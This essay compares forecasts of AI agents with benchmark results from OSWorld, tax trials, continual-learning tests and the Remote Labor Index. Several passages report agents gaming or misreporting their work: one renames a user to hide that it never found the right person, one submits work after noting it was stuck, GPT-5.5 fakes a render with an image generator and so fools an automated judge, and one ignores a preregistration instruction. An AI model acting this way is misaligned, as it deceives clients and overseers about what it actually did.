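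GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) reports that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld in late 2024. In July 2025 the benchmark's developers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. According to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*, they fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, so scores from before and after the release are only roughly comparable. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists a score of 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

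Models reached the human score in February or March 2026. Future Humanism (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March, against 72.4% for people, and called it the first general-purpose model above the human level. Its lead amounts to only about ten tasks out of 369. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 72.5% in February, which is best described as a tie because the difference is less than one task. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.4%, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, a clear lead of about forty tasks.

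These scores depend heavily on how a model is trained and run. Wizwand also lists GPT-5.2, released a few months before GPT-5.4, at 8.6%. GPT-5.4's score is nearly nine times as high, but the list combines results from different evaluators, and the newer model is unlikely to have been that much more capable. Someone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated how close agents were to the human level.

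*AI 2027*'s forecast of a 65% score by mid-2025 came true in November, three to five months late, depending on when one thinks mid-2025 ends. When its authors graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026, progress on the quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. That is a respectable result for a forecast that many readers considered wild, though it covers only the part of the scenario that extended existing trends.

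The obstacles Patel described did not stop progress on OSWorld, but they applied mainly to much longer work. An OSWorld task is short, comes with complete instructions and has an answer that a script can check, so slow feedback is hardly a problem.

### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks than the original OSWorld. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for the new model, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise from 20.6% to 72.6% does not necessarily mean that agents became more than three times as good over the summer.

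The June and September scores measure different things. The June score counts a task only if the agent got everything right, while the September scores give credit in proportion to the parts it got right. The September scores also come from an August version of the benchmark and cover only tasks that an agent can do without internet access.

The scoring rule alone could account for the whole gap. Suppose that each task has five parts, and an agent gets each part right 72.6% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial-credit score is 72.6%. The share of tasks on which it gets all five parts right is

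$$0.726^5 \approx 0.20,$$

or about 20%. With ten parts, the share falls to about 4%. Real mistakes are not independent, since one early error can ruin everything after it while other tasks go perfectly, and this clustering raises the share of fully completed tasks. All that follows for certain from a partial-credit score of 72.6% is that the agent fully completed at most 72.6% of the tasks.

Partial credit is still useful for comparing models on the same test. OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol, and did better work. The value of a partial score to an employer depends on the job. Half of a literature search can save a researcher an afternoon, but if one line of a tax return is wrong, someone has to check the return to find the error.

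Astra also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model can locate items on the screen in professional software. Sol had scored 76.9%. Since Astra locates items this well but still loses more than a quarter of the available credit on OSWorld 2.0, most of its remaining mistakes there are probably in planning, understanding the task or checking the result.

OpenAI's leaders described the model in stronger terms. *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* (Kim, 2026) quotes co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that Astra "can really do anything a human can do with a computer without an API". Kim, a technology writer, had found OpenAI's browser agent slow and clumsy a year earlier, but reported that Astra handled his basic financial spreadsheets with ease. His experience supports the claim of rapid improvement, but OpenAI's own scores on longer tasks do not support Brockman's statement.

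### The Form 1040 demonstration

One of the clips that OpenAI published with Astra shows the model doing a tax return. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* labels it "Filling in a Form 1040". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the model can draft a return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer states an employee's wages and the tax withheld from them.

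This is the middle of the tax test, where the agent receives the document it needs, enters the figures and produces a draft. For an employee with one job and no complications, that may be most of the work, because the boxes on a W-2 correspond closely to lines on the return. But small-business owners have to report their income and expenses themselves, and the records may be spread over an inbox, several shopping accounts and a drawer.

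Drafting a tax return from a W-2 leaves out searching email, Amazon and Slack, writing to people who owe an invoice, deciding about the champagne, and submitting the return to the IRS. It is close to what Douglas was confident an agent could do in May 2026, which was to click through TurboTax and fill in the boxes. It also fits Patel's prediction of impressive demonstrations in 2026, so it gives neither of them much reason to change his mind.

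OpenAI's claims about asking questions are more relevant to Douglas's forecast that models would flag uncertainty. OpenAI says that Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. An agent that did this reliably would solve a large part of the tax problem, because the user could settle the doubtful expenses in a few minutes. But the claim rests on the company's own tests and examples, and it isn't specific to taxes.

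Independent tests of tax preparation are scarce. In the best-known one, from 2025, the tax software company Column Tax gave models all the information they needed for a set of simplified federal returns, and the best model calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence of what Astra can do. The test does show that the calculation itself is an obstacle, even when all the information is provided.

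The largest reported trial kept accountants in charge. LeoDex's *OpenAI, Thrive Holdings launch 97% accurate self-improving tax AI* describes a system that drafted 7,000 tax returns, mostly for individuals, estates and trusts, in a network of more than 30 accounting firms. The accountants corrected the drafts, and the system learned from the corrections. The accountants reported saving about a third of their preparation time and handling 50% more returns. These are the same result, since spending a third less time on each return lets an accountant prepare 50% more of them in the same hours.

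The 97% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured. If 97% of the entries were right, a return with 30 entries would be entirely correct only about 40% of the time, assuming independent errors. If 97% of the returns were right, about 210 of the 7,000 still contained a mistake. Either way, someone has to look for the errors, which may be why the accountants saved only a third of their time.

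Results from autumn 2026 mostly concern speed and other kinds of office work. Basis, a company that builds agents for accountants, found that Astra completed a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time Sol needed, according to OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*. Basis, an OpenAI customer, ran the test itself, and OpenAI published the result. The speedup doesn't show that Astra made fewer mistakes.

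OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (October 2026) named specialized business software as the company's next goal. OpenAI is working with Ironclad, which makes contract management software, to turn contracting work into training tasks, and is looking for ways to teach models a company's business rules. This is the kind of effort Douglas meant when he said that somebody had to care. The need to train for contracts separately also suggests that general computer skill did not carry over to specialized office work as fully as OpenAI would have liked.

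OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and promised better computer use and professional work in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. The scores include partial credit, so they do not show how many assignments the model finished without a mistake.

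### Benchmark forecasts and job forecasts

The table gives the position in early December 2026. It includes Erdil's forecast about flights.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | What would count as success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | He gave no measure | Too vague to grade |
| Clinton, April 2025 | Virtual employees begin to appear within a year | Agents with their own roles and accounts, in unstated numbers | Too vague to grade |
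| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 | The score | Came true in November 2025 |
| Erdil, 2025 | Agents can book a flight by the end of 2025 | A correct booking | Plausible, but he set no pass mark |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Photoshop effects and flight booking by May 2026 | An agent does them on request | Plausible, given the OSWorld scores |
| Douglas, May 2025 | No highly trustworthy tax agent by May 2026 | People still have to check the returns | Apparently right |
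| Douglas, May 2025 | Reliable expense receipts by the end of 2026 | An agent files them without regular correction | Undecided |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Models point out their own doubts by the end of 2026 | They do so during real tasks | OpenAI claims progress; undecided |
| Douglas and Bricken, in Patel's paraphrase, June 2025 | Personal taxes end to end by the end of 2026 | The agent collects the records, asks about doubtful cases and files | Not publicly demonstrated; undecided |
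| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of a small business's taxes by 2028 | As good as a competent manager's work in a week | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Roughly the same milestone in early 2028 | A superhuman coder, which he treats as equivalent | Not yet due |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade until agents work like employees | An agent one would take on like an intern | Not yet due |

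The only forecast that named a benchmark has the clearest outcome, and it came true a few months late. Forecasts about small tasks, such as booking a flight, probably came true as well, but nobody had agreed on how often the agent must succeed for a forecast to count. Forecasts about agents as employees did worst, mainly because the forecasters never said what would prove them wrong.

One benchmark forecast is not enough to establish the pattern, but there are good reasons to expect it. AI companies can train models for the kind of task a benchmark contains and measure their progress every week. A benchmark task also comes with all its files and a script to check the result, whereas much of the work of doing a business's taxes is finding out what is missing.

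Even a perfect forecast of OSWorld scores would have been a poor guide to the tax test. Models passed the human score in early 2026, but accountants were still correcting the drafts in the tax trial reported that May. An agent could still pass Patel's version before December 31, but a convincing trial by then would be difficult because the IRS normally starts accepting a year's returns in late January. Large numbers of people won't be able to hand an agent their 2026 taxes until then.

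## What the job needs beyond operating a computer

Preparing a tax return is a single task, while an employee is useful largely because of what she does over many weeks. Suppose a furniture importer hires a woman to handle supplier invoices from home. In her first week she reads the handbook and several months of email, and she learns how the firm works, some of which nobody has written down. In the second week her manager writes, "Can you sort out the Danish account?" She has to turn this vague request into a plan to find the disputed invoices, work out what the firm owes and propose a payment. One invoice lists 40 chairs but the delivery note lists 38, so she has to work out whom to ask (the warehouse supervisor) and when (before she pays).

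In the third week, a monthly report, an angry supplier and a colleague's request all need her attention on the same morning, and she has to decide what to do first. She also has to remember that in her first week the manager told her to record shipping costs separately. Before sending her first monthly report, she reviews her work and notices that one total looks too high. She finds she paid an invoice twice and reports the problem, although nobody else had noticed it.

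She does all this work on a computer, but very little of it is difficult because of the computer. By the end of the month, her manager also gives her shorter instructions and checks less of her work, because she has become better at the job. Whether an AI agent can improve in this way is the most disputed item on the list.

### Patel's case for continual learning

Patel's view came from trying to use language models in his business. He spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These were short tasks with text as input and output, which should have suited the models well, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it, because the person would learn what he liked.

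In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel compared instructing a model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, and the teacher improves the notes for the student after that. No notes would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by playing it, listening and adjusting.

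Patel agreed that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs but became good after he showed it his own rewrites. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Some scaffolds condense a long session into a summary to preserve what the model has learned. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to lose even more outside programming, where less of what a worker learns is text.

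Bricken had told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped in mid-2025. He gave no calculation, and nobody can check the estimate because progress did not stop. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, an AI video editor would understand his channel and audience as well after six months as a human editor would.

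He expected enormous effects once this happened, because copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learned. (Employers would presumably have to agree to share it.)

Patel (2025) added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that an industry now builds exercises that teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He thought this made little sense if AI models would soon learn the way people do. But employers prefer to hire people who already know Excel, and a developer only has to teach a model Excel once for every copy to know it. So training in advance could be worthwhile even for a model that learned well on the job.

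### The replies by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo

Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the rough date, but he thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model, using both outside feedback and the model's own judgment of its work. He saw two weaknesses, both improving, that make this work less well for models at present. They are worse than people at judging their own results, especially when training rewards them for results that merely look good, and they learn less from each example (poor sample efficiency).

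He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. In mid-2025 agents could not match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, and an engineer doesn't need six months of experience at a firm to outperform them on such tasks. He thought agents usually failed because they got confused or were bad at working as agents. He guessed that some extra training on examples would solve the problem with Patel's transcripts, and that developers hadn't made this easy to do.

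Greenblatt ranked the obstacles that agents faced in 2025. Agents have become much better at software since then, so even if he was right at the time, learning may now be a bigger part of what holds them back.

Kokotajlo thought continual learning was their only serious disagreement, and he gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. With research speeding up as in *AI 2027*, he expected an advance due in 2032 at the normal pace to arrive in the same year as the superhuman coder. His date therefore depends on his forecast for automated research, and someone who doubts that forecast has little reason to prefer 2028 to 2032.

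### Long context, notes and further training

Developers already have several substitutes for learning on the job. The simplest is long context, where the scaffold keeps the whole history of the work in the model's input so every correction remains available to the model. This takes a lot of compute as the history grows, and once the history no longer fits, the scaffold has to cut or summarize it.

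Another substitute is written memory. The agent keeps a notepad, or a separate program extracts facts from its work and retrieves the relevant ones later. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests an agent on streams of 100 subtasks. After each subtask, the agent can write reusable instructions for itself, which it can revise later. This resembles Patel's saxophone lesson, since the notes improve but the underlying model does not change.

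Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples from the job. But new training can overwrite what a neural network learned before, as researchers demonstrated in 1989. The daily updates to Agent-2 in *AI 2027* are fine-tuning of this kind, based partly on records of real work.

### Measuring whether agents improve

An agent can do well on a series of tasks because it was good at them from the start. To separate learning from ability, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests each system both with its history from earlier problems and with a fresh start on every problem. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose table names are deliberately obscure. It can run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher for using fewer, so remembering what the tables contain can raise its score. Halfway through, the database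 changes format and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with history} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, gained an average of 25.4% over six kinds of work. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and about the same with a program that retrieved old notes, but only 8.6% with a more elaborate memory system that cost over three times as much. Agents often kept a wrong early belief even after feedback contradicted it.

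These results support Patel's complaint that notes lose something. They do not test Greenblatt's reply, because Asawa and colleagues included no system that updates the model itself. The longest series also had only tens of problems, whereas an employee's full history would soon be too long for any model's input.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is more like a job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments, and each series is set in one role. In one series, an engineer reviews an old chip design, diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, gets the security architect to approve them and writes a notice for customers, using earlier findings at each stage. An agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist before moving to the next assignment. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of assignments and completing 23.3% of series, even with one chance to revise each failed submission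 after a hint about what was wrong.

Those figures seem to show an agent that learns badly, but they largely reflect the rule that assignments an agent never reaches count as failed. Opus 5 passed the five stages in 103, 68, 47, 40 and 28 of the 120 series. It therefore attempted 378 assignments and passed 286 of them, or about 76%. An agent that never learned anything and had a constant 76% chance on each assignment would complete

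$$0.76^5 \approx 0.25,$$

or 25% of the series, close to the actual result. The later checklists are longer, so some learning may be hidden behind the steady pass rate. As the exam's own authors point out, measuring it would take another run in which the agent's memory starts empty for each series.

Improvement within a single task is easier to find. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) let agents work for 12 hours in each of 134 environments and found that their average score followed a smooth curve,

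$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time in hours, $S_{\max}$ is the level the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. With the values for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93), the score is about 30% after one hour, 48% after six and 51% after twelve. The second six hours therefore add only about three points. This is the sort of learning Patel saw within a session, stretched over a long working day. It does not tell an employer what the agent would still know the next morning.

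### A simulated software company

A job also involves working with other people. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with a code repository, shared files, a project tracker and a chat program. Language models play the agent's coworkers, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. The 175 tasks include programming, project management, finance and personnel work, and some require the agent to get information from a coworker.

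When Xu and colleagues updated their results with newer models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, fully completing 30.3% of the tasks and scoring 39.3% with partial credit. It took about 27 steps per task, at a cost of about $4. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work, although most people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suggest this is partly because AI developers concentrate on coding, and partly because code is public while firms keep administrative records private.

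Many tasks that required the chat program went badly. In one, the agent asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent considered the task finished without contacting her. In another, the agent could not find the person it needed to question, so it renamed another user to have that person's name. An employer would probably mind the second failure more, because the agent hid the problem instead of reporting it.

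Newer scores are hard to find. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company* (2026), a page that compares model prices, ranked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first in October with 52.4%. The figure is secondhand, and the model dates from 2025, so the best current agents may well do better.

Even a perfect score would leave much of the invoice clerk's monthly work untested. Xu and colleagues wrote the instructions so that a person would not need to ask the boss for clarification, and each task starts in a freshly prepared environment, so the agent never has to build on its work from an earlier week. They also did not measure how well people do on the same tasks.

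### Asking for missing information

A new employee often has to discover that she is missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this, using 300 programming and database tasks. Each task leaves out, blurs or contradicts three to five necessary facts. One request, for instance, concerns "quick pit stops" in a racing database but does not define "quick". Most gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. It can then question a simulated colleague, who answers if the question is about a real gap and otherwise says it is irrelevant.

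Models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. OpenAI's models mostly failed to detect that information was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at detecting this, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

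They also trained a smaller model with rewards for useful questions and penalties for useless ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database work also helped with programming. This suggested that larger models could learn to ask too, and they soon did. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the test's public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 27.7%. By October the ranking listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The top score is now about what the spring models achieved when they were given all the information.

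Such a rise within months is a good reason not to assume that a weakness of current agents will last. But the rise may overstate the progress. Two hundred of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. A task also counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so a model that scores 79.7% might succeed on as few as 41% of single attempts. Finally, the agent has only one colleague to ask, who is always available and always right, so it never has to work out that the warehouse supervisor is the person who knows about the chairs.

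### Long projects and self-criticism

Over a long project, an agent has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, runs a coding benchmark that tests this over 196 checkpoints in 36 programming problems. GPT-6 Astra passed 69.4% of the checkpoints on core functions but only 16.3% by the strictest standard. With effort lowered to medium, it passed 14.8% by that standard, only three checkpoints fewer, at about a third of the cost, but its code was more bloated. Each problem has an average of five or six checkpoints, so the test is still far shorter than a month of employment, although experiments in which agents run small shops go on for longer. None of these tests makes an agent choose between competing requests, as the invoice clerk had to in her third week.

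A model's ability to judge its own work is hard to score automatically, so much of the evidence comes from users. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and wrote about it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked it to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden into something enjoyable. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes when Mollick complained, but it had not identified any of them on its own. Mollick reasonably wondered whether he had failed to say what he wanted, though a good employee would often have guessed.

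Mollick also had the model write a research paper, which he thought was close to a real contribution. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had told it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. Instead, it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

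## Tests on real freelance projects

Mollick could see what was wrong with his model's work because he was in effect the client. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge AI agents' work as a client would, on a large set of projects that professionals have already done, mostly for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released the index in October 2025. An agent receives the brief and files for a project, and the evaluators compare its work with the professional's.

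### From the brief to the score

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. After discarding unsuitable ones and adding a few dozen from other sources, the researchers had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Many involve video, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio or architecture.

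Each project consists of a written brief, any files the professional needed, and the finished work, which serves as the reference. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects were very large (the longest took 450 hours). The professionals reported these figures themselves.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as photography, and work that depends on clients or teammates, such as tutoring and project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the test easier than freelancing in general, since an agent never has to find out what a client wants and is instructed not to ask questions. But they made the test harder by also excluding content writing, because they judged that AI could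 already do many of those projects.

Three evaluators judge each piece of the agent's work by majority vote. They ask whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

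Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Other checks are more convincing. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every piece of work that the evaluators had passed, and two of these researchers also examined a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

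### The first results

Manus, the best of the first six agents, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The combined price of those projects was $1,720, out of $143,991 for the whole set. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through text commands, but only two when it worked through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Such a small difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that computer use helped.

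Mazeika and colleagues categorized the problems that evaluators described in about 400 evaluations. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because one piece of work could have several problems.

| Problem | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | A childlike drawing made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
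| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

Mazeika and colleagues traced many of these problems to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant inspecting a building design or playing a game. Few of the problems were simply failures to click the right button. Agents did better when the work was mostly writing, coding or generating a single image or sound. For example, they separated vocals from music and produced Halloween advertisements for a recipe site's sale.

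### From 2.5% to a reported 41.3%

The automation rate rose slowly at first, then much faster. The table shows selected agents, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
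| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores up to July come from Scale Labs' public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Fable 5 initially scored 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if it had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

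The November scores are less certain because they come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), an industry analyst's blog post that credits them to Anthropic's published comparisons. If human evaluators judged the work by the same standard, Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5 had four months earlier. Anthropic had reason to choose comparisons that favored its model, so confirmation from the index's developers would be stronger evidence. The increase is at least plausible, since *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists vision among the model's improvements, and most of these projects have to look right.

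Hinchcliffe says the score has doubled roughly every three months, but warns against extending that pace to 2030. The pace could not last another six months, because two more doublings from 41.3% would take the score past 100%.

Small differences between agents mean little with only 240 projects. If the projects are a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval around Fable 5's 15.8% runs from about 12% to 21%. The overall rise is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied.

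### How much the setup changed

Better models explain only part of the rise. In the first round, computer-use agents had one hour by default, and no agent could spend more than $30 on a project. The average cost was $2.34. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that this setup made the models look less capable than they were, partly because much of the software they needed was not installed.

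The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the agents had far more resources by July. Each had up to 24 hours per project on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. It could operate them through the screen or use text commands, and it had a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

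The Center also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client might. The first agent revises the work until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center found that agents overrated their own work and that the critic improved the results. This is a fair test of what a model can do, but a customer who runs the model without a critic may get worse work than the score suggests.

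Better models probably account for a large part of the rise in scores, although their effect is hard to separate from that of the July setup because the ranking includes no older model in that setup. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 already had more software and a much longer time limit, yet it scored only 3.75%. In July, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same setup, though with a larger budget.

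Opus 4.8 clearly beat the human score on OSWorld, which tests short computer tasks, but completed only 8.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. OSWorld's human score came from students, while the Remote Labor Index compares agents with professionals, which is more relevant to an employer. A forecast that remote work would be largely automated once agents passed the human score on OSWorld would have been badly wrong in the first half of 2026.

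### A floor plan with a faked render

In one of the ten public projects, the client wants a new bathroom and furniture layout for an apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from a property register, site photographs and some measurements. The scan is in meters, but the client wants dimensions in feet and inches. A door from the living room to the veranda appears in a separate image of measurements. The toilet must be mounted on the wall at a marked position.

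The client asks for three bathroom designs. Each must include at least three renders (realistic images made from a 3D model), samples of the finishes and the model itself. The client also wants six furniture layouts. The designer chooses one and draws lighting, electrical, toilet-installation and flooring plans for it. The designer must also redraw the original floor plan to scale. Brand and Burnham give a time of 22 hours for what appears to be the same project.

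All these files have to describe the same apartment. If the designer moves a wall in the 3D model, it should move in the renders and the plans too. This makes the project harder than producing a dozen good files separately, and a builder working from inconsistent files could make an expensive mistake.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the 3D model that came with it was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety found that the agent had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture might well have approved it. Fable 5 drew a more accurate floor plan and built a more detailed 3D model, but the Center judged that a client would not have accepted its work either.

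### Why the automated judge failed

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to act as a judge. The judge opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The Center adjusted the judge's passing threshold until its combined pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

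| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge would have credited GPT-5.5 with about 43 completed projects instead of 15. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could be useful for comparing models.

The Center's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To spot the faked bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file, move through the room and notice that it doesn't match the picture. An agent that can't reliably operate the software is likely to miss this. The passing threshold may also have been misleading, because the Center set it using earlier models whose mistakes were often obvious. As agents learn to make work that looks finished, a threshold based on obvious mistakes will probably let more bad work through.

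An agent needs computer use to check its work as well as to produce it, which most forecasts overlook. A firm that wants AI to do the checking needs an agent that can inspect the files properly. The critic in the July setup improved the results, so an imperfect reviewer can still be useful. But the judge's scores show that an AI reviewer's approval cannot yet safely replace a client's.

### Longer projects were not harder

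METR's time horizons rest on the observation that the longer a software task takes a skilled person, the less often a model completes it. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in freelance projects by grouping them by how long they had taken the professionals, but success rates stayed about level or rose slightly as projects got longer.

The Center thinks this is because people and models find different things time-consuming. A skilled musician can quickly write down music by ear, but current models cannot do it reliably. A digital illustration might take a person hours and a model minutes. When a test mixes music, illustration, architecture and programming, these differences can hide any effect of length.

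The data don't rule out a weaker version of the time-horizon idea, in which longer projects are harder within one kind of work, because GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects and each group contained just a few successes. A ten-room floor plan, for example, is presumably harder than a two-room one. But these results don't support the prediction that agents will take over all one-day remote projects first, then all one-week projects. For a firm choosing what to delegate, the kind of work seems to be a better guide than its length.

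### SWE-Lancer

In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork for which freelancers had earned a total of $1 million. In some tasks, the model had to fix a bug or add a feature, and automated tests ran the program to check that it worked. In others, it had to choose the best of several freelancers' proposals, as a manager would.

At launch, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public part. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 79.9% of the coding tasks. At that time, the best agents completed only a few percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

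Both benchmarks draw on Upwork, so paid freelance work is harder for AI in some fields than in others. Programs can test code but can't reliably check whether an animation looks professional. The recent rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI can also improve quickly at work that is hard to check automatically, though the scores started much lower.

### What an automation rate implies

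The 41.3% automation rate applies to 240 projects, most of them visual, and counts a $50 logo the same as a $5,000 animation, so it does not measure the share of all remote work that AI could do. If, purely for illustration, work of this kind made up a third of all remote work, agents that completed 41.3% of such projects could do about 14% of remote work. The rate would not show how much of the other two thirds they could do.

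Mazeika and colleagues consider their sample highly representative of freelance work because its average completion time matches that of a sample of Upwork jobs and its mix of work resembles Upwork's list of categories. But the list doesn't show how many jobs are in each category, and they acknowledge that software makes up a larger share of actual Upwork jobs. Agents are good at software, so they might score higher on a sample weighted by number of jobs. More client meetings and more clients who change their minds might lower their score.

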